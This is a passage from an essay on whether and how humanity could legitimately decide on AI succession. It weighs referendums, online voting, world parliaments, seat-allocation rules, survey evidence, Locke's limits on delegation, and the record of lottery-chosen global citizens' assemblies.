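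This kept the vote secret but did not protect voters from violence. The agreement had left security to Indonesia. Militias supported by Indonesian forces killed more than a thousand people, burned much of the territory and drove most of the population from their homes. An Australian-led force arrived on 20 September with Security Council approval and Indonesia's consent. The UN then administered the territory until independence in 2002. V-Dem now classifies the country as an electoral democracy.

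South Sudan held its independence referendum under a 2005 peace agreement that ended a long civil war between Sudan's government and southern rebels. A Sudanese commission ran it in January 2011 with help from the UN. Many voters could not read, so the ballot showed one raised hand for separation and two clasped hands for unity. The law required a turnout of at least 60% of registered voters. Nearly 98% voted, and 98.8% of the votes were for independence.

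Sudan's president accepted the result, and South Sudan became independent that July. In December 2013 the new country fell into its own civil war, in which hundreds of thousands of people died. The referendum's huge majority and correct procedure did not protect southerners from this war, though the vote did not necessarily cause it, and they may still have been right to leave.

The two votes give some reason for optimism about the practical work. Poor people with few documents and little schooling turned out in very large numbers to answer a simple question. However, the two electorates totaled only about 4.4 million people, less than 0.1% of the world's adults, and in both cases the government that stood to lose territory had agreed to the vote.

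The two sides also had to agree on who could vote. The peace agreement promised the disputed district of Abyei a simultaneous referendum on whether to join the south. That vote did not go ahead because the two sides could not agree whether nomads who grazed cattle there for part of the year counted as residents.

East Timor also shows how much a vote can depend on outside enforcement. The troops came from countries that had no part in the dispute. After a world referendum on AI succession, every country would be a party to the dispute, including those with the strongest armies, so no outside country could enforce the result.

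### Voting by phone

Online voting would remove the need for the 6 million polling stations. The Dubai Future Foundation's *Whole-Planet Voting* (2023) describes a future in which people vote on global problems after AI analysis shows them how each choice would affect them, their country and the world. It lists low turnout and misuse of the platform among the risks. The AI analysis would be especially awkward in a vote on succession, because voters would be relying on AI systems to help them decide whether AI systems should take over.

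"Proof of personhood" schemes try to make up for the lack of a world electoral roll. They use documents or biometric data to check that each account belongs to a different living human, and some can do this without revealing the person's name to the organisers. A developer who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as blaisekonya is building a global voting project of this kind, the World Association, which the developer calls an early experiment. Members who pass an identity check get a non-transferable voter ID and a basic income in the project's own currency, the "world drachma".

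Such checks would have made it much harder to vote twice on the Vote World Parliament website, and in principle they could let people vote without their government's help. But they don't make online voting available to everyone. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people lack access to a digital ID they can use for online transactions. In the countries it surveyed that have such an ID system, only about 32% of adults said they had a digital ID. An online vote held today would give people in rich countries far more influence than people in poor ones.

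Coercion is a worse problem, because no identity check can detect it. The scheme can confirm that the woman holding the phone is a real and unique person, but not whether her husband, her employer or a party official is watching her vote. A non-transferable voter ID does not help either, since she can hand over the phone. A polling booth deals with this by making her vote alone.

Estonia, which has offered online voting since 2005, lets people vote again and counts only the last vote. This helps a coerced voter if she can later vote in private, but not if the person coercing her keeps her identity card until the polls close, or if her government can watch her phone.

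If people voted by phone, they would have to trust that their phones recorded their choices correctly. Officials can recount paper ballots without relying on software, which would be a considerable advantage if people feared that AI systems might interfere with the vote. Online tools might help people discuss the question or sign a petition, but they are a poor substitute for polling booths in a decision this important.

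### If large states refuse

Some governments would probably refuse to hold the vote. China has 17.2% of the world's people and the United States has 4.2%, according to DataReportal. If both stayed out, almost 79% of humanity could still take part.

If some countries stayed out of a global vote, a large enough majority in the rest could still settle the result. The figures here assume that each country's share of voters matches its share of population and that turnout would have been the same everywhere. Without China and the United States, a side that won 64% of the vote would have more than half of the full total even if every voter in those two countries had opposed it. If every closed autocracy stayed out, it would need about 70%. If every autocracy stayed out, even a unanimous vote would not be enough, because the remaining countries have only 26% of the world's people.

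But this arithmetic does not give the result authority over people who had no vote. Christiano's argument applies only to losers who had an equal say. A Chinese citizen whose government closed the polling stations had no say and did not choose to stay out. If the organisers tell her that her side would have lost anyway, they are replacing her vote with an assumption about how she would have voted.

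Requiring a free vote in every country would let any dictator block humanity's decisions, which would be a serious problem if a decision were urgent. The organisers could not solve this by accepting whatever numbers a dictator reports, because the votes could be invented. They would need the power to reject a country's results, but using it would exclude people whom their government had already cheated.

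If only some countries voted, a yes could not authorise succession for everyone, because succession would also happen to people who never had a chance to refuse it. A no would be more useful, because the countries that took part could forbid succession in their own territory without claiming to speak for anyone else. A large no vote would also make it very hard for a company to claim that humanity had agreed.

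If only some countries took part and they voted no, they would still have trouble stopping anyone outside their borders. If the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, both refused to take part, the voters might still be most of humanity, but the companies most able to build humanity's successors would be in countries that hadn't voted.

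## A world parliament or federation as the deciding body

Voters or national legislatures would choose the several hundred members of a world parliament, who would study AI succession, debate it and vote. The question would then not have to be put to 5.8 billion adults. No such parliament exists, and the proposals range from a purely advisory body to a federal world state with its own police.

### From an advisory assembly to a world state

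The most modest proposal is a United Nations Parliamentary Assembly. It would represent citizens and sit beside the General Assembly, which represents governments. Campaigners would start with members of national parliaments who could question UN officials and make recommendations, then add direct elections and stronger powers over time. The General Assembly could create the body under Article 22 of the Charter, which Organ and Murphy suggest using for a citizens' initiative.

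The model for a UN parliament is the European Parliament, which began in 1952 as an assembly of national parliamentarians with little power. Europeans first elected it directly in 1979, and it gained an equal say with governments over some laws only in 1993. In its early years, a UN parliament would be able to publish an opinion on succession but not to permit or forbid anything.

In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a revised UN Charter under which the General Assembly could make binding laws on disarmament from the start and a world police force could enforce them. Larger countries would have more seats, up to 30, and the smallest would have one. National governments would keep control of everything that did not concern peace.

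The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024) is a modern draft of the same kind. It keeps the General Assembly, with one vote per country, and adds a Parliamentary Assembly of 400 to 800 members. Each country would decide whether its legislature or its voters choose its members, who could not take instructions from their government. In its *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*, the Forum says the world would need both bodies because the General Assembly's authority comes from representing states, while the Parliamentary Assembly's would come from representing their citizens.

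Article 15 of the draft matters most for AI. If both assemblies determined that a situation "threatens human species survival in whole or in part", they could pass resolutions that bind every state, override treaties and apply directly to companies. A resolution would need four-fifths of the votes in each assembly. It could restrict people only as far as strictly necessary, and the International Court of Justice could strike it down.

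The assemblies could use this power against a company whose AI seemed likely to kill everyone. They would have a much weaker case against a handover that left people alive and comfortable but powerless, because the species would survive. Article 15 also offers no obvious way to permit succession, since resolutions must aim to relieve the threat. The draft reserves all undelegated powers to states or "to the people", and the power to permit succession appears to be one of them.

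Even a ban could easily fail. If all 193 member states voted, 39 could block it, and the 39 smallest have well under 1% of the world's population.

A full world federation would have a constitution, an elected parliament, an executive and courts, and today's countries would become something like the states of India or the United States. The parliament could make laws for individuals and companies without asking national governments to sign each one. One such design is the Earth Constitution, which national legislatures and then voters would ratify. A federation could also begin with a few willing countries and admit others later, but it could not represent humanity until nearly every country had joined.

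### Where the campaigns stand in 2026

Democracy Without Borders launched the campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly in 2007. By December 2025 more than 1,800 members of parliament from 138 countries had backed it, according to *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In *For democratic representation at the United Nations*, the campaign still presents the assembly as a first step towards global democracy.

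The campaign's recent successes are endorsements. It reports in *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* that a 2026 declaration by civil society groups asked governments to consider creating a parliamentary body. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said the idea "attracted" her at the September 2025 relaunch of a coalition for UN Charter reform. The coalition is now called Article 109, after the Charter's provision for a review conference.

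Parliamentarians now have an annual hearing. About 141 of them from 46 countries attended the two-day event in February 2026, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (2026), an organisation of national parliaments. They could discuss UN reform with experts but could not make any decisions.

### Seats for India and Tuvalu

India has about 1.45 billion people and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has about 10,000. The rule for allocating seats determines how much influence each country and each of its citizens has.

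| Seats allocated | India's seats for each Tuvaluan seat | Weight of one Tuvaluan, if one Indian counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| By population | 145,000 | 1 |
| By square root of population | 380 | 380 |
| Equally by state | 1 | 145,000 |

Allocating seats by population treats people equally and follows most directly from Christiano's argument for an equal say. But it is impractical if every country must have its own seat, because India would need 145,000 members if Tuvalu had one. A parliament of normal size would have to group small countries into shared constituencies.

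Giving every state the same number of seats treats self-governing communities as equals. Tuvalu is a country just as India is, and if seats were allocated by population, its people could be permanently outvoted. But equal seats would give India no more say than Tuvalu over a decision that affects every Indian.

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist, published the mathematical argument for the square-root rule in 1946. It assumes that each country's delegation votes as a bloc, following the majority at home, and that citizens vote independently, each as likely to vote yes as no. The chance that one person's vote decides the result in a country of N voters is then about √(2/(πN)). If everyone voted, that would be about 1 in 48,000 for an Indian and 1 in 125 for a Tuvaluan. The Tuvaluan's chance is about 380 times greater, so India's delegation needs about 380 times the voting power of Tuvalu's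 to give citizens of both countries equal influence on the world result.

The square-root rule therefore aims to give people equal influence, but only when delegations vote as blocs. If India's members belonged to different parties and divided their votes in line with Indian opinion, allocating seats by population would treat people more equally. The rule also assumes that people vote independently of one another, but millions of voters respond to the same news, especially where a government controls it.

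The draft Second Charter favours small countries more than allocating seats by the square root of population would. It gives every country at least two seats and no country more than 10% of the total. In an assembly of 600, the largest allowed in its first ten years, India could have at most 60 seats to Tuvalu's two, a ratio of 30 to 1. The minimum seats for 193 countries would take up 386 of the 600, almost two-thirds. In the smallest assembly the draft allows, which has 400 seats, only 14 would be left to allocate by population.

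### Public support for a world government

Ghassim and Pauli (2024) tested the assumption, common among opponents of world government, that the public would never accept it. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. It randomly assigned respondents different descriptions of a world government and asked how strongly they supported or opposed it, on a six-point scale with no neutral option.

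One group read only the term "world government". Other groups also read that people would be represented through elections or other forms of participation, that the government would handle global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, or both. In 2021 the researchers also tried versions about COVID-19.

| Description | Support, countries weighted equally | Support, weighted by population |
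|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Focused on global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Focused on COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and focused on global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and focused on COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

Because the groups were random, the descriptions must have caused most of these differences. In Australia, 53% opposed a world government when it was described without further details, but 71% supported one described as democratic, Ghassim and Pauli report in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Citizens Worldwide (Including Australia) Support a Democratic World Government*.

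Majorities in 16 of the 17 countries supported the democratic version focused on global issues. The exception was the United States, with 45%. Support was next lowest in Russia (56%) and Argentina (58%). In India, about 80% were in favour, 34% strongly. In China, about 71% were in favour, but only 6% strongly.

Support was generally higher in countries that were populous, poor, weak or unfree. In free countries it averaged about 66%. (The 56% in EJIL: Talk!'s summary of the survey is probably a misprint, since the answers in the paper add up to about 64%.) People may partly be judging what their own country would gain. *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) found that people's preferences about UN reform depended on whether a reform would increase or reduce their country's influence.

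These results show that most people do not reject the idea outright, but they are much weaker evidence that people would vote for a particular world government. The descriptions did not mention taxes, soldiers or how many seats each country would get, and respondents did not hear a campaign against the proposal. The samples came from online panels, and 1,263 people in China and 1,034 in India account for about two-thirds of the weight in the population-weighted results.

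Support for a world parliament or federation does not imply much demand for one. In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim found that most people did not see global governance as highly undemocratic.

The "strong popular mandates" that Ghassim and Pauli say reformers have do not cover AI succession, because somebody who wants a world government to deal with climate change has not authorised it to end government by humans.

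### Despotism, a missing public and the route there

Immanuel Kant worried in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a single world state would become a "soulless despotism". He thought laws lose force as a government extends over more territory, so a world state would crush whatever was good in its peoples and then collapse into anarchy. Later critics emphasise that nobody could escape a world tyranny, because there would be no other country to take them in. There would also be no foreign armies to overthrow it, as they have overthrown some dictatorships.

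Kant thought a world republic was right in theory but that states would refuse to join one, so he settled for a voluntary league. Robert Goodin, whom Ghassim and Pauli cite, replies that a single government ruling everything is "simply not on the table". Modern federalists would divide power between a parliament, an executive and courts, and leave most matters to national governments.

That is a good reply to someone who imagines a world emperor, but it is less reassuring when the federation's task is to prevent AI succession. To enforce a ban, the federation would have to inspect data centres in the United States and China and override both governments if they resisted. A federation too weak to do this would pose little danger of despotism, but its ban would depend on the two governments' cooperation. The Global Governance Forum proposes both a standing UN peace force and disarmament, which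 would help with enforcement but leave countries less able to resist if someone seized control of the central authority.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes something narrower, a union in which countries restrain one another from using the most dangerous weapons. Ghassim and Pauli note that it would not need to be democratic. Such a union might be enough to enforce a ban on succession, but it would have no right to consent to succession on humanity's behalf.

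Another objection is that a parliament needs a public whose members can debate one another. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, argued in 1995 that Europe could not become a full democracy by strengthening its parliament, because Europeans lacked a common language, media and parties. People across the world have even less in common, so the losers in a world vote might see the result as foreigners imposing their will.

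The philosopher Jürgen Habermas replied to Grimm that institutions can help create a public, since people start arguing across borders once they have something to decide together. India's experience supports him to some extent, since it has sustained a national parliament with more than twenty officially recognised languages. The European Parliament has Europe-wide party groups, but national issues still dominate its elections, and turnout fell from 62% in 1979 to 43% in 2014 before recovering to about 51%. Succession would at least give everyone the same question to argue about, but that alone would not make people trust each other's votes.

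The most serious objection is probably practical. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the UN Charter, so no single country can veto the meeting. But changes take effect only if two-thirds of all members ratify them, including China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five would therefore have to agree to the draft Second Charter, which would let the two assemblies override their vetoes in the Security Council. The Global Governance Forum calls this a "wager" that the five would rather accept the change than risk isolation.

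Metta Spencer, in *Fix the World*, argues that nobody can currently hold a free and fair worldwide election, and that most people "might rightly fear" an elected world parliament. The survey casts some doubt on her claim about fear, but the difficulties of holding a world referendum support her claim about elections. The Second Charter lets national legislatures choose members, so it doesn't need elections everywhere. In a closed autocracy, a legislature controlled by the ruling party would choose representatives for people who never freely elected it.

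Campaigners answer that Europe also started small. But the European Parliament took 41 years to gain an equal say over some laws, even though its member states were democracies that already cooperated closely. Scher and colleagues' treaty, or something like it, might have to hold back superintelligence for that long while a world parliament developed. Disasters have sometimes sped up reform, as when the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the UN, but AI succession may leave humans unable to reform anything afterwards.

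### Locke on handing over the power to make laws

Even a world parliament with fair elections and fairly allocated seats would need authority to decide on succession. Section 141 of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains an argument against its having that authority. Locke argues that because the people set up a legislature and choose its members, it has only the power they gave it, which is "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", and it cannot pass that power to anyone else.

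If Locke is right, the restriction applies first to national parliaments, which cannot transfer their lawmaking power to a world federation just by ratifying a treaty. Ireland follows a similar principle. In 1987 its Supreme Court ruled that the government could not ratify a European treaty without amending the constitution, which requires a referendum. Britain's Parliament, by contrast, took the country into the European Community in 1973 without a referendum. British voters approved membership two years later, and Britain eventually left.

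The argument applies more directly to a world parliament that voted for succession. Such a vote would give AI systems control of the law, which would be making legislators in Locke's sense. A ban on building successors would be an ordinary law that a later parliament could repeal. An elected world parliament could therefore have a mandate to forbid succession but no mandate to permit it.

Legislatures already let ministers and agencies write detailed rules, but this does not breach Locke's principle, because a legislature can cancel those rules or take the power back. An AI that drafted laws for a human parliament to accept or reject would not breach it either. The principle is harder to apply if parliament hands over powers gradually. It might keep the right to take each one back but come to depend so heavily on the AIs that it no longer could, perhaps without ever having voted on a permanent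 transfer.

Express authorisation by the people would answer Locke's objection in section 141, because he says the people may decide who makes their laws. They could approve the transfer in a referendum, or adopt a constitution that clearly gives parliament the power to make it. A general clause about "existential threats" would not be enough, nor would an election in which succession was one issue among many.

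Locke also argued in the *Second Treatise* that a majority could bind people only after each of them had agreed to join the same political community, and humanity has never formed one. Separate referendums in each country would partly avoid this problem, but a country that voted no would not have authorised anything. Locke further held that parents cannot bind their children by agreement, and that the people always keep the power to remove a legislature that betrays their trust. If the AIs could not be removed, today's voters would be giving away a power that he thought belonged to their descendants too.

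Express authorisation would also require a world referendum, bringing back the practical difficulties that a parliament was supposed to avoid. A parliament would still be useful before the vote, because its members could spend months questioning experts, write the ballot options and set out what would happen if voters said no.

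## Global citizens' assemblies: how members were chosen and what happened

A citizens' assembly could do the same preparatory work without elections. Organisers pick members by lottery and balance the group to resemble the population. Civil society groups have tried this twice with members from across the world, on climate change in 2021 and on food in 2026.

The two assemblies provide evidence about whether organisers can gather a small group that resembles humanity, and whether its members can then discuss a hard question properly. Neither assembly had any power over governments, and whether such a body could ever bind other people is a separate question.

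### The 2021 lottery

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis aimed to bring together 100 people and ask them how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". There is no list of the world's people to draw names from, so the organisers first chose places by lottery. The Global Assembly describes the method in *The Core Assembly*.

1. Places. An algorithm picked 100 points on the map using NASA's data on population density, so a crowded area was more likely to get a point than an empty one. A cap kept the most populous countries from getting too many.
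2. Hosts. The organisers looked for a community organisation near each point, such as a library, a sports club or a religious group.
3. Candidates. Each host had to find four to six willing people within 200 kilometres of the point, by stopping them in the street or knocking on doors. The organisers preferred this to phone calls or letters because it would not favour people with a mobile phone or a formal address, as they explain in the Global Assembly's *How we will select the participants*.
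4. The final draw. Software picked one person for each point from a pool of 675, so that the 100 together matched the world's population by gender, age, schooling and attitude to climate change.

*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), gives the most detailed account of the results. The points fell in 49 countries and territories. China and India had 18 each and the United States had five, while about three quarters of the UN's member states had none. Countries without a point included Haiti and the Pacific island states, which are badly exposed to climate change, and Japan and Mexico, which each have more than 120 million people. Belgium and Singapore had one each.

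The final draw closely matched the target population on the characteristics that the organisers measured. Half the members were women, and 17% were 60 or older, against a target of 18.1%. About 32% had never been to school or had left before the age of 12, almost exactly the world figure. Very few international meetings have such a large share of members with so little schooling. The largest gap was among people who had stayed in education until at least the age of 20, who made up 21% of the members and 16% of the target population.

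Recruiting candidates, the step between the map and the final draw, was much less random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but some members already knew their hosts from language courses or working together in civil society groups. COVID-19 lockdowns made door-knocking impossible in many places. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event, and a host in Latin America said that recruiting on the street was too dangerous and that "you have to find people who are in your life".

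Curato and colleagues suggest that recruiting through acquaintances may be unavoidable in close-knit communities. That seems right, but this method favors people who already have contacts in civil society. If hosts in many places recruited this way, selecting more places would not correct the bias.

### Sixty-eight hours online

Members met by video for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December 2021. They did most of their work in groups of four to six, with a facilitator, a notetaker and the members' own hosts or translators. All members met together on Saturdays. Each member received $600, or just under $9 per hour of meetings.

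In the first session, members told stories about their great-grandparents and described the lives they hoped their great-grandchildren would have, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. They spent about two weeks learning about the crisis and voting on principles, then drafted a declaration in the last ten days of October and approved it by majority vote. The organisers launched it on 1 November at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow, 25 days after members first met. Members followed the summit online and revised the text in December.

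The preamble of the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* states that a lottery selected the members "to represent the interests of the citizens". But according to the evaluation's glossary, which Curato and colleagues adapted from the organisers' report, each member represented only themselves, and together they approximated a sample of humanity. The glossary seems more accurate, because nobody outside the assembly had authorised the members to act for them.

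It is hard to tell how many members dropped out. The Global Assembly's published process plans put the number of participants at 98, not 100. The response rate to the members' survey started at 91%, fell to 27% in one round, recovered to 79% in the next, and ended at 70%. It doesn't measure dropout, because some members who skipped one round answered the next. The evaluators think that members had too little time to fill in the questionnaires.

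### Unequal members and influential experts

Curato and colleagues surveyed members in six rounds, watched sessions, and analysed transcripts, expert testimony and 56 news articles. They also interviewed 63 people according to their appendix (48 according to the main text), including 13 members. They sought out members with little schooling, bad internet connections or homes in conflict zones, which was a good way to find problems but not to measure how common they were.

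Curato, one of the evaluators, had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and her research centre was a founding partner. The evaluators disclose both ties, and their criticisms are substantial enough that the evaluation does not seem promotional.

Language was one of their main concerns. Members spoke at least 13 languages, but the organisers used English for the expert material and the instructions, and 64% of members needed a translator. Translation quality varied a lot. An observer noted that translators would reduce members' long remarks to a sentence, leaving out the stories and nuance. A South Asian member who understood Hindi heard a translator give opinions that the Hindi speaker had not expressed. If this happened in an assembly on AI succession, the official record could attribute views to members that they did not hold.

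Taking part was also much harder for some members than for others. Some joined from their kitchens a few minutes before a session, while others had to borrow generators or travel to a town with a working connection. One woman in South America rode a motorbike 12 kilometres to meet her host and translator, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. Hosts supplied tablets, microphones and technical help, which let many people take part but also made them dependent on their hosts.

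The choice of experts may have affected the outcome most. A committee of nine specialists chose the assembly's question and guided the selection of speakers and the content of the information booklet. It focused on what the world could do within five years. Curato and colleagues think this focus helps explain why members hardly discussed more radical ideas, such as giving up economic growth. The material also covered cutting emissions in much more depth than adapting to a hotter climate, although adaptation matters greatly to the poor countries where many members lived. A five-year horizon would be even more limiting for AI succession, since most of what is at stake lies further in the future.

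Most members had little chance to challenge what they heard. Experts recorded their talks in advance, and members could question them directly in only one plenary session. Many members compared the assembly to a classroom, with the facilitator as the teacher. A member from Central Africa said they would accept answers only from the experts or facilitators, not from other members.

One of the declaration's main recommendations concerned ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, which campaigners want to make an international crime. On 21 October, the day drafting began, the director of the Stop Ecocide Foundation had testified about criminalising it. The evaluators found that members supported the idea on general grounds of fairness, without looking closely at how it would work or whether it would be effective. The testimony may not have caused the recommendation, but different speakers could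 easily have led to a different declaration.

Members were also very polite to each other. One from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member. As a result, the group missed the kind of disagreement that an assembly is supposed to work through.

### The effect on COP26

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the assembly, and Scotland's first minister spoke at the launch of the declaration. The assembly was also represented at five events in the accredited-only area of COP26. But these were outside the formal negotiations, and Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced climate policy.

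They give several reasons for this. No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond. The question was so broad that it led to general statements negotiators could not easily use. The organisers had more experience of running assemblies than of climate diplomacy, and the declaration was ready too late for them to build support for it before the summit.

Some of the organisers never expected the 2021 assembly to change the negotiations, and later described it as a pilot to prove that a global assembly was possible. But their website had announced an assembly "to influence COP 26". Several members were disappointed, and one from Western Asia concluded that world leaders had not listened before and would not listen now.

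The assembly had a clearer effect on its members. In the survey, 97% of those who answered called the experience very or quite valuable. Some became activists, and one took a job with an environmental organisation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, the organisers also encouraged people who had not won a seat to hold their own community assemblies. The evaluation did not cover these community assemblies.

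### The 2026 assembly on food

The Global Assembly on Food and Climate ran from 17 January to 14 March 2026. It asked what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* describes the design, which kept the two lotteries and the local hosts but changed much else.

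| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 | 105 |
| Countries and territories | 49 | At least 60 |
| Candidates sought for each place | 4–6 | 5–10 |
| Time online | 68 hours | 42 hours |
| Result | Declaration, by majority vote | 22 calls to action, by consensus |

The organisers set maximum quotas for countries and UN regions, required at least 60 countries to be represented, and gave slightly more weight to the countries most vulnerable to climate change. Curato and colleagues had recommended including the worst-affected areas. These rules depart slightly from equal treatment because they reduce the chance of selection for people in the largest countries.

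The discussion plan also responded to a weakness of the 2021 assembly. Members would describe the present situation, agree on goals and then compare ways of reaching them, including who would lose from each option and how to limit the harm. They had 14 three-hour sessions, which was less time than the 2021 members had.

*Climate and food from a global perspective*, a report by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more direct democracy, confirms that members reached consensus on all 22 calls. The organisers say in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* that members questioned and challenged what they heard until they agreed. But people can also agree out of politeness, or because the proposals are too general to object to. On AI succession, a text that satisfied supporters, opponents and members who wanted to wait might not decide anything.

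The 2026 assembly was more closely connected to a government than its predecessor. Its organisers were supporting Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate summit and wanted to create a "Citizens' Track" in the UN climate process. But COP30 took place in November 2025, two months before the members first met. The organisers addressed the calls to everyone from local communities to international organisations, and planned to promote them through a cultural campaign and a coalition of sympathetic institutions. It is too early to know whether the calls will affect policy. At least one member, Anna Mbabazi, took the discussion back to her village in Uganda.

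The assembly had hardly grown since 2021. The organisers of the first one had hoped to draw 1,000 places in future, and one of its hosts spoke of more than 10 million people taking part every year, according to *Global Assembly demands climate action*. In 2026 the organisers defended having only about 100 members by arguing that a small group has better conversations. This is plausible, but a small group also represents humanity less reliably.

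### What a hundred people can represent

With 105 seats for the whole world, a person's chance of getting one was less than one in 50 million. Nearly everybody can therefore be included only in the sense that somebody like them takes part, and how likely that is depends on the number of seats.

If organisers could draw n people completely at random, the chance of missing a group that makes up a share p of humanity would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 100 seats and a group of 1%, or about 80 million people, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Japan and Mexico each have about 1.6% of the world's people, so each would be left out of a random draw of 100 about a fifth of the time.

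The number of seats also determines how precisely the assembly reflects opinion. If humanity is evenly divided on a question, the share in favour will differ from one half by no more than the margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.25/n), in 95% of random samples of n members.

| Seats | Chance of missing a group of 1% | Chance of missing a group of 0.1% | Margin of error on an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
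| 100 | 37% | 90% | 10 points |
| 105 | 35% | 90% | 10 points |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 3 points |

The five extra members in 2026 barely changed the chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the world's population. An assembly of 300 would be much less likely to miss such a group, and one of 1,000 would almost never miss it. But even an assembly of 1,000 would often have no member from a group of eight million people.

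In the hypothetical referendum on succession, 58% of the world voted yes. If 58 of 100 randomly chosen people had voted yes instead, support worldwide could easily be from 48% to 68%, so nobody could be confident that a majority of humanity agreed.

Unlike a poll, an assembly's final vote indicates at best what people would think after hearing the same evidence and having similar discussions. The formula is valid only if people answer independently, but assembly members talk to each other for weeks, and one persuasive speaker might change twenty votes, so the true uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Organisers could estimate how much larger by running several separate assemblies on the same question and comparing their results.

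Balancing the sample helps only to a limited extent. In a random draw of 100 people, the number of women would usually be between 40 and 60, and balancing can fix it at 50. This makes the result more precise only if men and women tend to disagree. If gender, age, schooling and region together accounted for 10% of the variation in opinions about succession, balancing on all four would reduce the margin of error from 9.8 points to 9.3.

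Clustering, or recruiting several members from the same place, makes a sample less precise. It would be cheaper to recruit five people in each of 20 places than one in each of 100, but neighbours often share a religion, a government and sources of news, so the fifth person adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people from each place and ρ measures how similar they are. With five people per place and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.4, so 100 members provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones. Both global assemblies largely avoided this problem by seating one person for each point, but they had to find about 100 hosts to do so.

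Refusals are a worse problem, because adding seats does not fix them. If humanity were evenly divided on succession but opponents were half as likely as supporters to accept an invitation, supporters would hold about two thirds of the seats. An assembly of 1,000 would put support at 67%, give or take 3 points, when the true figure is 50%. Refusals also make small groups easier to miss. If members of a 1% group were half as likely as others to accept, a 100-seat assembly would have none of them about 60% of the time, up from 37%.

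This could easily happen in an assembly on AI, since people who distrust computers may not want to spend weeks on video calls. Balancing members by age and schooling would not reveal the problem. If a 50-year-old farmer who was sceptical of AI refused, the organisers could replace him with an enthusiastic farmer of the same age and schooling, and the assembly's figures would not change.

Organisers can balance an assembly by conviction only if they know how many people in the world hold each view and have a question that reliably identifies those people. The 2021 assembly tried this. Hosts asked candidates whether climate change was a global crisis, and 32% of the eventual members had answered no, close to the 33.1% that the organisers took from UN survey data. Yet Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they studied. Some sceptics may have kept quiet, but the evaluators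 also point out that many members felt they knew too little to answer the question meaningfully, and that a person can take climate change seriously without calling it a crisis. Matching the survey figure therefore did not ensure that members' beliefs about climate change were representative of the world's.

There are no comparable world figures for opinions about AI succession. The balancing software would treat two 35-year-old engineers in Lagos as interchangeable even if one thought it would be a sin to hand the future to machines and the other longed for it. A lottery sometimes picks people from very small groups. Abraham Jayariyu, a leader of the Indigenous Wayúu people of Colombia and Venezuela, was a member in 2026, but another draw would probably not include any Wayúu.

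If one person in 1,000 firmly supported succession, nine out of ten assemblies of 100 people would have no such member. Those assemblies might reject succession unanimously without hearing a sincere defence of it. Organisers could reserve seats for supporters, but supporters would then have a better chance of a seat than everyone else. Organisers could instead invite supporters to speak as experts, but then a committee would again be choosing whose arguments the members heard.

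## Whether an assembly chosen by lot could bind everyone else

Suppose organisers solved these problems, and a representative sample of a thousand people studied AI succession for months and then voted on it. Billions of others would not have voted. Why should those who disagreed accept the result?

### Landemore's case for the lottery

The political theorist Hélène Landemore gives one of the most developed answers in *Open Democracy* (2020), which defends letting assemblies chosen by lot make laws. Her argument has roughly four premises.

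1. Consent cannot explain why elected representatives bind people who voted against them. At best a majority chose them, and no society has ever agreed unanimously to majority rule. An assembly is therefore not uniquely defective because outsiders never consented to its members.
2. Representatives are democratic if everyone had equal access to the position. Elections favour people who are rich, charismatic or well connected, whereas a lottery gives everyone in it the same chance.
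3. A diverse group of ordinary people can judge well. Landemore argues that diversity matters more than the average ability of the members when a group solves problems, especially very uncertain ones, because nobody knows in advance whose perspective will help.
4. The assembly can bind the public only if a majority has voted to use the lottery. The public does not have to approve the individual members.

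The premise about equal access works best in small places. Landemore's example is Belgium's German-speaking region, which has about 76,000 people and a permanent citizens' council of 29. A resident's lifetime chance of serving is 67%. She admits that in a large country the chance is "close to null" even with 1,000 seats, but she doubts that this is much worse than having one vote among millions.

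A new world assembly of 1,000 people every year for 60 years would seat 60,000 people, or about one in 97,000 of today's adults. A world referendum would at least count every voter's view, even though a single vote would be very unlikely to change the result, whereas an assembly would not count the views of people who aren't drawn. Landemore replies to people who miss out that rotation gives everyone a chance over time. But humanity would permit succession only once, so they would not get a later turn at making that decision.

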